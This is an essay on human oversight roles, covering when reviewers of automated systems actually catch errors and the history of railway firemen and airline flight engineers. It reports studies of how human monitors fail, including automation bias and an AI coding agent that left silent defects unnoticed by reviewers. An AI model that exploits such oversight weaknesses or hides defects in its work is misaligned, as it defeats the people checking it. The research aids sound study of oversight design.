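# When Human Oversight Roles Exist for Job Protection Rather Than Safety

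## What makes a human role real oversight, and what keeps it in place

A person in an oversight role watches a machine or another worker to notice errors and correct or stop them. Railways, airlines, power stations and hospitals have long employed people in such roles. Lawmakers now extend them to automated decisions through human-review mandates, which legally require that a person check, approve or be able to overturn a machine's decisions. When the machine improves, its owner often wants to drop the overseer and save the wage. Unions, legislators or voters sometimes prevent that to protect safety, jobs or both.

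The motive for creating or keeping an oversight role is a poor guide to whether the role improves safety. A worker whose job a union saved purely for the wage can still catch dangerous errors, while a legislature that requires a human check purely for safety can end up with someone who approves everything. Disputes over particular roles, such as the fireman on a diesel locomotive or the third seat in an airliner cockpit, tend to confuse three questions: why the role was created, why it was kept after the technology changed, and what its holder does during a shift. Railways hired firemen to feed coal to steam engines, but that does not show whether a fireman on a diesel ever spotted a danger the engineer had missed.

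*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) classifies the reasons for putting people in automated systems. Some people are there to correct errors. Others fill "warm body" roles, which exist to protect jobs, so the person only has to be present. A "stand-in" shows that something has been done about the risks of automation, and a "liability sponge" takes the blame when things go wrong. The paper's example is a person at the wheel of an automated truck, who could be there to correct errors, because a union insisted, or to take the blame. These categories describe only a role's purpose, and the paper acknowledges that a stand-in may also do useful work, so someone has to look at the work to find out whether it is useful.

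### Four conditions

In real oversight, the overseer catches some errors that would otherwise have gone through. Nominal review is a human step that exists on paper but rarely or never changes the outcome. A role counts as real oversight only if its holder meets four conditions.

1. The overseer can see the fault. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, no instrument showed the staff whether water covered the reactor core.
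2. The overseer has the skill and time to judge it. A clerk with ten seconds per file may look straight at a wrong figure and not work out that it is wrong.
3. The overseer has the power to change the outcome. A factory worker with a broken stop button can only watch.
4. The overseer has reason to use that power. An inspector who must write a report for every rejection, and none for an approval, has a standing reason to approve.

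*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar list from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. By its definition, an effective overseer needs four things and nothing more: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the third condition above, and the paper explicitly excludes "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what to do about it, and covers the first condition and much of the second.

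Sterz and colleagues' list differs from the four conditions in three ways. First, they deliberately leave out competence, because they regard a competent person simply as one who is more likely to meet their other requirements. In a dispute about staffing, competence should be listed separately, because an employer can cut training and working time. Second, their "fitting intentions" are a state of mind, whereas a reason to act also includes paperwork, pay and blame, which they treat separately as influences on the overseer. Third, they make self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow it through, a separate requirement. One of their examples is a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person fails the first of the four conditions, because a distracted overseer does not see the fault.

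Sterz and colleagues also observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. A liability sponge takes the blame for an accident without having had the power to prevent it, so they are not morally responsible for it, even if a court holds them liable.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A person can have working instruments, training and a stop button and still miss a fault, because long watches wear attention down. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, whose 1948 experiments had people watch for brief, occasional signals. They detected clearly fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

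Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a signal from the background) from criterion (how sure the person has to be before reporting one). Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to a stricter criterion, while others by Jane Mackworth and Taylor pointed to weaker sensitivity. A third possibility is that people sometimes stop looking for a while. The psychologist Hancock raises a more radical objection, that the decline is a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose an artificial monitoring task. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which people also got worse over time at detecting critical events.

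Rare failures are even harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) covers experiments in which people sorted items into targets and non-targets, and missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed over half the targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and a mature machine fails far less than 10% of the time.

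People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured this tendency in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

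Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the screen.

The aided students in Skitka's experiment still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. They scored about 11 more on the 88 events the aid handled properly, but about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong, where they responded correctly to fewer than half. So the person and the machine together did better than the person alone, but the person was a poor safeguard against the machine's failures. People who want to abolish an oversight role and people who want to keep it could both cite this experiment, but each side would need to say which of these two results matters.

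An overseer's other duties seem to matter a good deal. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation with steering and fuel tasks while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, they caught far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently either way. An employer who fills an overseer's idle hours with other duties, to get some value for the wage, may therefore be weakening the oversight.

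Recent studies of AI systems have found much the same thing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people the 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgment should have helped most. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the unassisted level on the 46 items the model got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on the 76 it got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left silent defects in its work. When participants missed these defects, they were often still highly confident.

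*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* describes people who made repeated drives with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. 19 of the 22 drivers stepped in only after passing a speed-limit sign and breaking the limit, and two hit the obstacle ahead.

Human checking can still work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it, and the bias was much weaker in those that gave experts realistic work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when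 the correction took extra work. Both findings bear on the fourth condition. People check better when they have a reason to, and a laboratory volunteer may have less reason than a worker who could die in the crash.

### Second checkers, catches and overrides

Many of the disputed roles are second checks, so the question is what a second checker adds to the person or machine already looking for faults. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur and the first checker misses 5% of them, or 50. An independent second checker who misses 20% of those 50 lets 10 through, which brings the total miss rate down to 1%. A second checker who trusts the first and looks less hard might miss 80% of the 50 and let 40 through, for a total miss rate of 4% with the same staffing and wage bill.

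| | Faults left by first checker | Share missed by second | Faults that get through | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second checker | 50 | 20% | 10 | 1% |
| Trusting second checker | 50 | 80% | 40 | 4% |

A second checker's value depends on how often they miss faults that the first checker has already missed. This rate can be much higher than the same person's miss rate when working alone, partly because of trust and partly because the faults that remain are the hard ones. Skitka tested the effect of a second person directly by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student also did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference. An on-screen reminder to verify did not help either.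 Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unflagged events they missed.

Adding more checkers can increase the share of faults missed if they decide by majority. With three independent reviewers who each miss 60% of faults, the majority misses about 65%. If any one of them can stop the process alone, the miss rate drops to about 22%, but false alarms increase. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found in practice that pooling answers did not lower the miss rate where targets were rarest and individuals missed more than half of them.

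To judge a reviewer, an organisation would ideally know the catch rate, the share of a machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The easiest figure to count is the override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, but a reviewer with a higher override rate can have a lower catch rate. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer changes 50 decisions, but only 5 of them were wrong. The override rate is 5% and the catch rate is 10%, and because the reviewer has spoiled 45 good decisions, the number of errors rises from 50 to 90. Another reviewer corrects 40 wrong decisions and changes no others. The override rate is 4%, the catch rate is 80%, and 10 errors remain.

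An override rate therefore proves little by itself. A low rate could reflect a careless reviewer or an excellent machine, and a high one could reflect badly designed jobs, in which Sterz and colleagues mention that people may overwrite outputs to feel needed. Experimenters can tell these cases apart because they know the right answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted wrongly following an AI aid separately from wrongly rejecting it, and found the first error in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among participants from the US Military Academy at West Point.

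Outside the laboratory, somebody has to create the known answers. One method, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for AI agents, is to plant errors in the output and see whether the reviewer finds them. This works for paperwork and software but is harder on a moving train, where a planted fault could hurt somebody. Some of that testing can happen in a simulator instead.

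The accident record is the natural measure of a role that guards against accidents, but it usually contains too few accidents to show whether the role works. Suppose a railway with one worker on board each train averages one serious accident every five years, and a second worker would halve that rate. If accidents are independent, the railway has about a 14% chance of an accident-free decade with one worker, and about a 26% chance of two or more accidents in a decade with two. A role that prevents half of all serious accidents could therefore look useless, or even harmful, for ten years. The near misses that a worker catches may also go unrecorded.

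### How safety and job motives meet in one rule

When the record doesn't show whether a role is useful, people with different stakes in it can all defend it on safety grounds. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such alliances work. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, he had been surprised to find that industries sometimes feared losing costly rules. His example was the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists make the public case for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts down their competitors for a day.

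Yandle wrote that companies and workers both look to regulators to protect them from rivals, new technology and anything else that threatens profits or jobs, and that a well-designed regulation can do this while the public sees only a measure in its own interest. In the case of an oversight role, the worried passengers are the Baptists and the workers whose jobs are at stake are the bootleggers. The comparison is unfair to the workers in one respect, because a train crew rides on the train and may want safety as well as the wage, whereas a bootlegger has no interest in sobriety.

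His account also helps explain the form these rules take. He argued that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce, and that they expect complaints from legislators if they forget the workers in those legislators' districts. An inspector can check a rule that requires two people in a cab by counting heads, while a rule that requires the crew to catch 80% of faults would need measurements that hardly anyone has. The headcount rule also tends to last, because those who fought for it made political sacrifices to get it and will defend it. Yandle expected reform mainly when something else changes, such as the technology, the cost of labor or what voters know about who pays.

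In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "crude". People who quote it often forget that it explains only why a rule has support. Finding a bootlegger in the coalition does not show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger.

Mixed motives do cause a problem, however. Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that warm body roles are "often cloaked in corrective arguments". They accept that the two purposes can reinforce each other, since someone whose job a rule protects may also correct errors. But they object that justifying a role this way hides the alternatives. A regulator worried about errors could demand a better machine, though that might eliminate the jobs, and if the real concern is the jobs, the public should be able to debate openly what keeping them is worth.

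Critics call such rules featherbedding, which means making an employer pay for more workers than the work needs. The term got this meaning on American railroads, managers use it far more than workers do, and the US Department of Labor called it derogatory in 1965. Whether a rule counts as featherbedding depends on who decides how many workers are needed, and Congress found no practical way to settle that. In 1947 the House of Representatives passed a bill against making employers hire more people than they "reasonably required". The Senate's negotiators disliked featherbedding too, but Senator Robert Taft said it was impracticable to let a board or a court declare that "so many men are all right, and so many men are too many". The final law banned only forcing employers to pay for services that nobody performs.

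The US Supreme Court showed how narrow that ban was in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953). Newspapers often received advertisements as ready-made molds, which left the printers with no type to set. Their union got an agreement that they would set the same advertisements again by hand, at regular pay, and then usually melt the type down. The trade called this "setting bogus", and it cost the *New York Times* about $150,000 a year. The Court called the practice wasteful but ruled it lawful, because the printers did perform the work. Justice Douglas dissented because he could not see how setting type only to throw it away was a service to the newspaper.

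Everyone in that case could at least agree on what happened to the type. But an overseer is supposed to prevent accidents, and a shift without one looks the same whether the overseer was useless or had nothing to catch.

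## Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railroads switched from steam to diesel between the mid-1930s and the 1960s. For most of that time a freight diesel still carried a fireman, although there was no fire to tend. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed to halt a rail strike, called the argument over these firemen the country's longest unresolved and most studied labor dispute. Railroads began removing firemen by the thousand in 1964, so both sides could cite accident records from before and after the change.

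### The work on steam and on diesel

Under the Railway Labor Act, the president can appoint an emergency board, a temporary panel that investigates a dispute and recommends nonbinding terms. One such board's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Taylor, Lewis and Osborne, 1949) compared the fireman's work on different engines. On hand-fired engines he shovelled coal, and between shovelfuls he called out signals to the engineer, watched the track and looked back along the train on curves. On engines with a mechanical stoker or oil burner, he mostly worked valves and could watch for longer, though still not constantly. On every steam engine he was close enough to the engineer to take orders or act in an emergency.

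Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but they had an engine room behind the cab. The fireman's main tasks were now to keep a lookout from the left side of the cab, call signals to the engineer, find and fix faults in the locomotive, and take over if the engineer fell ill. He met the four conditions for real oversight fairly well. A diesel cab gave him a far better view of the track than a steam engine did, he was usually learning the engineer's trade, he could stop the train, and he would be in any collision himself. His weak point was that he could not keep a lookout from the engine room. Union witnesses in 1949 said that he spent about 30% of the running time there, and railroad witnesses put the figure substantially lower.

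### The 1937 agreement

When diesels entered passenger service in the mid-1930s, some railroads wanted the engineer to drive them alone. They pointed to self-propelled passenger cars, which engineers had long run without a fireman. They also thought that mechanics from the repair shops, called maintainers, knew more about diesel engines than firemen, who were trained to tend a fire. Several early diesel trains ran with an engineer in the cab and maintainers in the engine room, and Taylor and colleagues judged the trains' safety and punctuality quite satisfactory.

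The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, responded by signing agreements with individual railroads in 1935 and 1936. Each agreement guaranteed a fireman on diesels and listed engine-room duties for him that maintainers were already doing, such as looking after the generator, heating and air conditioning. The National Diesel Agreement of February 28, 1937, extended the guarantee to the whole industry. It required a fireman on diesels pulling streamlined or main-line through passenger trains, and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds resting on its driving wheels.

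The union clearly wanted to protect jobs. Its president told local leaders that the agreement would create about 230 jobs immediately, but that preserving firemen's jobs on future locomotives mattered more. Safety also played some part, because the fireman's advocates had stressed the need for two men at the front of a passenger train. Feinsinger, Kerr and Rosenman (1963) wrote in *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 154* that they did not know what the railroads got in return. Railroads owned very few diesels in 1937, so the agreement cost them little at first. By 1963 it protected roughly 30,000 freight and yard jobs.

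### The claim for a second fireman

The engineers' union soon asked railroads to add an assistant engineer to each diesel, and the firemen's union asked them to add an extra fireman. In 1943 an emergency board recommended against both as a general rule, but it recommended that the fireman on fast main-line passenger trains stay in the cab whenever the train was moving. The board thought freight trains did not need this rule because the head brakeman, the member of the train crew who rode at the front, customarily watched the signals while the fireman was in the engine room.

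In 1949 the firemen's union demanded a second fireman on every diesel used outside the yards. It argued that there was almost continuous work in both the cab and the engine room, and that one man could not be in both places. On passenger trains, firemen were required to stay in the cab while the train was moving. The union said they broke this rule to keep to the timetable, and that stopping the train to check the engine risked a collision from behind. On freight trains, it argued, the brakeman was distracted from watching the track by his own duties, lacked a fireman's training as a lookout, and was taking over firemen's work. The union's spokesmen denied that they were asking for featherbedding.

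Taylor and colleagues accepted that assurance and concluded that a diesel did not contain two jobs. Firemen on electric locomotives also divided their time between the cab and a machinery room, and the union had not argued in this case that this was unsafe. Diesels had lower accident rates than steam engines. The engine-room tasks were simple, and when something went wrong an alarm nearly always sounded in the cab. The union was also demanding a stricter standard of lookout on diesels than on any other locomotive, including the thousands of hand-fired engines still in use, whose firemen spent much of each trip shovelling.

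The union lost the case, but its complaint had raised the question that later decided the fireman's future, which was whether the brakeman was a competent lookout. If he was, a freight diesel had one more lookout than the railroads thought it needed.

### From the 1962 commission to Award 282

In November 1959 the railroads served notice that they wanted an unrestricted right to decide when a diesel should carry a fireman. The unions responded with their own demands, including firemen on locomotives the existing rule did not cover. Both sides agreed to put the matter to a Presidential Railroad Commission with five members from the railroads, five from the unions and five from the public. The commission held 96 days of public hearings, and its public members rode trains to watch crews at work.

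The commission reported in February 1962 that firemen were not essential enough to the safe and efficient operation of freight and yard diesels to justify a rule requiring them on all such engines. It recommended that railroads no longer be required to hire new ones. A Canadian Royal Commission studied the same question for the Canadian Pacific Railway's freight and yard diesels. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin*, a federal court in Arkansas accepted that most of the facts in both reports were accurate (Henley, 1967).

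Several states had full-crew laws, which set the minimum number of people who must work on a train. Miller (1965) recounts in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* that the American commission noticed the number of brakemen and other trainmen changing when a train crossed into a state with such a law, although operating conditions stayed similar. The commission inferred that the railroads and unions did not always think the larger crew necessary. Judge Don J. Young described a similar practice with firemen, whom one railroad carried on its through trains under Ohio law until just past the Michigan border. There they got off and either waited for a southbound train or went back to the yard office. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dropping a worker at the border shows only that the railroad will not pay for him voluntarily.

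The railroads accepted the commission's report and the unions rejected it. In spring 1963 President Kennedy appointed Emergency Board No. 154. Its members, Feinsinger and colleagues, found the two sides closer than their slogans suggested. The railroads accepted firemen on passenger trains, where only two people rode in the cab. The panel wrote that the railroads always had, though some had wanted an engineer alone in 1935. On freight diesels, the railroads did not deny that most of the fireman's work needed doing, but said two people in the cab could do it instead of three. The unions hinted that some daytime jobs in yards and on branch lines could be eliminated.

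Feinsinger and colleagues therefore proposed to settle the question job by job. The panel wrote that "safety" and "hardship" were "merely words except as they take on meaning" in particular situations. When a fireman's post fell vacant, the railroad could leave it empty. The union would have five days to protest, and would have to show that the change unduly endangered safety or overburdened the remaining crew. If negotiation failed within 15 days of the protest, an outside party would decide within another 15. The post would stay empty during the dispute.

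This plan did not produce a settlement either. With a national strike days away, Congress passed Public Law 88-108 on August 28, 1963, which sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. Arbitration Board 282 had two members from the railroads, two from the unions and three from the public. Congress disliked imposing terms on unions and employers, so it limited the board's decision to two years.

The board issued Award 282 on November 26, 1963. It first found no evidence in the record for the charge, "frequently and irresponsibly made", that freight and yard firemen were paid for doing no useful work. It then removed the requirement to employ most of them. The board found that on freight trains outside the yards, the head brakeman's usual presence in the cab "obviates the need for a fireman". The public members thought firemen clearly performed useful services, but agreed with the 1962 commission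 that those services did not justify a fireman on every diesel.

A third lookout can do the job well and still add little, so there is no contradiction here. In the earlier example of 1,000 faults, an independent second checker caught 40 of the 50 that the first had missed. An equally good third checker would catch 8 of the remaining 10. A third lookout as alert as the second therefore prevents a fifth as many accidents, and fewer still if the lookouts rely on one another. On passenger trains the fireman was the second lookout, which also explains why the railroads could accept firemen there and oppose them on freight trains.

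The board made two exceptions. One was that no yard engine could run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, a device that applies the brakes if the engineer lets go. Yard brakemen often worked on the ground, passing signals, so an engineer without a fireman could collapse with no one else in the cab. Taylor and colleagues had noted reasonable doubts about how reliable such devices were, which may be why the award required them to be in good operating condition.

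Under the other exception, railroads listed the crews from which they wanted to remove firemen, and the union could veto the removal for 10% of them. Its choices were final, although it was supposed to make them on grounds of safety, undue work and adequate service to the public. The board was convinced that some jobs still needed a fireman to prevent an "excessive safety hazard".

The D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company* (1969) shows how the rule on dead-man controls worked in practice. Galveston Wharves, a small Texas railroad, had five yard crews and no such controls. It listed all five crews, and the union vetoed one. The railroad ordered the controls early in 1965, but late deliveries and faulty equipment delayed them until December 1966. On January 3, 1967, it announced that four firemen's jobs would end the next day.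 The union objected that the award had expired nine months earlier, but the court ruled for the railroad because it read the award as a standing rule that these crews needed no fireman whenever the control worked. An inspector could still check such a rule easily, and unlike a simple headcount, it tied the fireman to a specific task that a machine might be able to do.

### Accidents after the cuts

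Railroads began removing firemen in spring 1964. By the time the award expired on March 31, 1966, they had eliminated about 18,000 jobs, roughly 60% of those it covered. They also cut the number of brakemen on some trains under the same award.

In oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific* (1968), the unions' lawyer, James Youngdahl, said that railroad accidents had increased substantially since April 1964, most steeply in the types that depend most on the crew. He said that collisions had "skyrocketed" since most firemen left freight trains, and that accidents caused by ignored stop signals, unsecured hand brakes and engineers who failed to keep a lookout had also risen sharply. He added that from 1962 to 1966, collisions had increased less on railroads that kept more firemen, and that train accidents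 had increased more slowly in Arkansas, where a full-crew law still required a fireman, than in states with smaller crews.

In reply, the railroads conceded that reportable collisions had risen, but pointed out that a collision was reportable only if the damage exceeded a fixed sum, which had not changed for years. If the threshold is $1,000, a crash that costs $950 to repair goes unreported, but an identical crash is counted once repair prices have risen by 10%. The railroads also said that accidents causing injuries had declined. Their lawyer, Robert Light, told the U.S. Supreme Court that about 40 railroad employees had testified for the unions and that none could name an accident caused by a smaller crew.

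That last point proves less than it seems, because an accident report can record that the engineer missed a signal, but hardly that an absent fireman would have seen it. According to Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the Supreme Court's 1968 opinion, many employees gave direct testimony about incidents in which a fireman's lookout had helped avert a serious accident. This testimony is the best evidence that firemen provided real oversight, though it does not show whether a brakeman in the same seat would also have seen the danger.

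In 1967, Judge Henley of the trial court had written that accidents of various kinds rose in 1964, 1965 and 1966 while casualties fell, and that both trends began before the award took effect. He concluded that the cuts had "no substantial effect on safety of operations", except that fewer railroad employees were on duty to be hurt. He also considered it pure speculation to blame crew size for the rising accident rate. The Supreme Court repeated the finding about accidents and quoted the trial court's explanation in footnote 11. Neither opinion gives accident rates or says how large the increase was.

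Henley's exception weakens one of the railroads' arguments, because removing one person from each cab can reduce employee casualties even if every remaining employee is in as much danger as before, or slightly more. The older trends don't settle the matter either, because Youngdahl claimed that accidents had started to rise faster in 1964, and a rising trend can still steepen. Comparing Arkansas with other states was a sensible way to test this, because longer trains and heavier road traffic would have affected both. But Youngdahl was an advocate choosing his own comparisons, and he gave the justices no numbers.

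The union's veto makes the evidence even harder to interpret. If the union used its 10% as the award intended, firemen stayed on the crews where they mattered most. An unchanged accident record would then show that railroads could safely do without the firemen they removed, but not that they could safely have removed them all.

A joint board set up under Award 282 to study the award's effects reported in January 1966. The two railroad members and the member from the engineers' union supported removing the firemen. The member from the firemen's union refused to sign and issued a dissent. The engineers' view matters because they lost a helper in the cab, but they also had an interest in the outcome. Their union had long competed with the firemen's union for places on diesels, and an engineer who ran without a fireman received extra pay.

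The union tried again in 1970 before Emergency Board No. 177. It presented econometric charts, an expert who testified that accident rates had risen because there were fewer firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on an engineer working without one. The railroads answered with exhibits meant to show that the changes in the safety figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board found the new evidence "not sufficiently compelling" to overturn earlier panels' conclusions, and said that most of what it heard repeated evidence those panels had already considered.

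The board did not print the figures or explain what was wrong with the charts. It relied heavily on the neutral members of every earlier panel, who had found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels except in rare conditions. But the main panels had reported by 1963, before the railroads removed anybody, so they could not have considered the later accidents. The board also held only five days of hearings, and its chairman had spent the first half of the year mediating between the two sides. Its report is good evidence that the union failed to prove its case, but much weaker evidence that the cuts did no harm.

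### Why the Arkansas laws survived

The accident figures reached the Supreme Court because of two Arkansas laws. A 1907 law required railroads with more than 50 miles of line to put six people on any freight train of more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. A 1913 law required railroads with at least 100 miles of line to use six-person crews when switching cars in cities.

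When legislators passed the two laws, all locomotives ran on steam and needed a fireman anyway, so the laws' practical effect, as Henley observed, was to add a third brakeman or helper. After the railroads switched to diesel, the requirement for a fireman protected jobs that had needed no protection in 1907. The railroads told Congress in 1963 that such laws, in 13 states, protected 25.9% of all firemen's positions in freight and yard service.

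By the 1960s, defenders of the laws openly cited both safety and jobs. Leslie Evitts, arguing for Arkansas, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the state's people thought the laws necessary for the safety of travellers and the welfare of railroad employees. Arkansas voters had rejected repeal in 1958 by 162,748 to 130,465. The unions handled most of the case. Evitts said the case would cost about $100,000, while the attorney general's office had $15,000 a year for all its litigation.

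The trial court, however, judged the laws only as safety measures. Their defenders argued, as a fallback, that a state could keep them as economic legislation, but the court refused to consider this because earlier judges had upheld the laws only on safety grounds. A legislature that wanted to protect jobs therefore had a legal reason to cite safety.

The railroads first argued that Public Law 88-108 had overridden the state laws. The trial court agreed in 1965, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Engineers v. Chicago, R.I. & Pac. R. Co.* (1966). The justices reasoned that Congress had stepped in to settle a dispute over union contracts, and that Arkansas had no such dispute because a statute set the crew requirements there.

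After a full trial, the lower court struck the laws down in 1967 on other grounds. It found that trains across the country ran safely with five people or fewer, and that by the mid-1950s the diesel fireman and the third brakeman generally no longer performed significant safety functions. None of the states bordering Arkansas required such crews on these railroads. Seventeen short railroads inside Arkansas, too small for the laws to cover, used crews of two to six and seemed to have no safety problems as a result. The judges thought any safety gain from a third lookout was "negligible and speculative and not worth the cost". They held that the laws unconstitutionally burdened trade between states and were unreasonable under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee.

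The Supreme Court reversed this decision as well. Justice Black held that the trial judges had decided a question that belonged to the legislature. He did not find that firemen made trains safer. The evidence conflicted, he wrote, and a court could not resolve the conflict against the state merely because the state lacked convincing statistics. Judges also could not put a dollar value on the extra safety and compare it with the railroads' costs, because how much to pay for safety was up to voters and their representatives.

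Black supported this with Award 282, which had mostly favoured the railroads. The award called safety "essentially a relative concept" and said that, above an adequate minimum, the right amount depended on all the circumstances. It also required firemen in yard engines without working dead-man controls, and a substantial percentage of the engines in Arkansas still had none. In 1966 New York's legislature had repealed two of the state's three full-crew laws but kept the one that required a fireman.

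He also accepted the exemption for small railroads. At least one of them ran its trains no faster than 35 miles an hour, while trains on the larger lines could reach 65 or 75, so a legislature could reasonably think the small lines less dangerous. The difference in speed also weakened the trial court's comparison, since the safety of small crews on slow trains is little evidence that they would be safe on fast ones.

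Justice Douglas dissented, as he had in the case about printers setting unneeded type. He agreed that Arkansas could pass such laws as safety measures, but thought that Congress had displaced them in 1963. No justice agreed that the trial court could throw out the laws because their safety benefit was too small. The Court thus decided almost nothing about whether firemen were useful, and people who cite the decision as proof of their usefulness misread it.

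### What the firemen cost, and how the job was to end

In November 1965 the firemen's union asked for most of the lost jobs back. The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that restoring all 18,000 jobs in 1969 would have cost $233 million, or about $12,900 per job. They already spent $179 million on firemen, so the total would have been $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income that year. They also said they had saved more than $1 billion since the award.

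These estimates came from one side, and they are not fully consistent. The existing $179 million works out to about $9,000 for each of the roughly 20,000 firemen still employed, well below the figure for a restored job. The two totals may cover different groups, but the board did not explain the gap. In the Arkansas case, the railroads had estimated the yearly cost of the full-crew laws at $7.6 million by adding up only the wages of the workers they considered unnecessary. Black pointed out in a footnote that smaller crews also had costs, which the railroads had not estimated, including the extra allowance for engineers without firemen, more overtime and slower work in terminals.

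Most arguments about ending the job concerned the people who held it. Feinsinger and colleagues wrote in 1963 that the railroads and the public had both gained from new technology and should help carry the burden it placed on workers. They recommended attrition (leaving posts empty when people go), retraining and severance pay, with better terms for longer-serving workers.

| Firemen | Terms that Feinsinger and colleagues proposed |
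|---|---|
| 10 or more years of seniority | Keep the right to a fireman's job, or choose to leave with retraining, severance pay or early retirement |
| Less than 10 years, in regular work | Keep the job until the railroad offers a comparable one, with moving expenses and up to five years of protection against lower pay |
| Irregular work in recent years | Take severance pay, or stay on a list for preferential hiring |
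| No recent work, or hired after it was clear that the job might not last | The railroad may end their employment |

The offer of a comparable job was plausible, because railroads had hired 6,000 new brakemen in 1959 alone. But if no senior fireman wanted the new job, the most junior one had to take it or resign with half the severance pay.

Firemen kept lookout, but railroads also drew their engineers from among them, so removing firemen threatened the supply of engineers. Feinsinger and colleagues had foreseen this and recommended a training programme if too few firemen remained to supply qualified engineers. By 1970 the union was presenting figures on a shortage of engineers, which it blamed on the cuts. An employer who judges such a role only by the errors its holder catches can easily overlook its value as an apprenticeship.

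Emergency Board No. 177 proposed to eliminate the freight and yard fireman's job by attrition. No fireman would lose his employment, and nobody hired after the agreement could join the firemen's seniority list. Firemen whom Award 282 had pushed into worse jobs would get one day, which the board called "Sadie Hawkins Day", to choose again in order of seniority. Railroads would train workers for promotion to conductor or engineer. The board also wanted Congress to make train crews retire at 65, partly for safety and partly because firemen could move into the jobs of about 4,000 engineers who had already reached that age. In return, the union would stop opposing the repeal of state full-crew laws.

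New workers would fill a combined job of fireman and brakeman. The railroads had said since 1959 that one person could do both, but the combined job became feasible only after January 1969, when the firemen's and brakemen's unions merged with two others to form the United Transportation Union. Before the merger, giving the fireman's lookout duty to a brakeman took work from one union's members and gave it to another's. The railroads and the new union agreed on most of the plan in the first half of 1970, but the talks then broke down over the use of portable radios.

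## The third crew member in the airliner cockpit

American airlines and their crews had a similar dispute over a third seat in the cockpit. From 1948, a federal rule required a flight engineer on every airliner above a certain weight. The government dropped the rule in 1965, less than two years after Award 282 let railroads remove most freight firemen. Through arbitration, pilots then won a third seat on a jet that two people could legally fly. The evidence is better than for the railroads because a presidential task force published accident rates for two- and three-person crews in 1981.

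### From flying boats to the 80,000-pound rule

The third crew member began as a travelling mechanic. According to the chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some of its aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote stops. In 1935 it added a flight engineer with a federal mechanic's rating to the crews of its Clipper flying boats.

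Domestic airlines had better-staffed airports and less need for a mechanic on board. The Boeing 307 flew with a cockpit crew of three from 1940, although its certificate required only two. During the Second World War, the military put flight engineers on its four-engine C-54 transports, but airlines that flew these aircraft after the war converted the cockpits for two.

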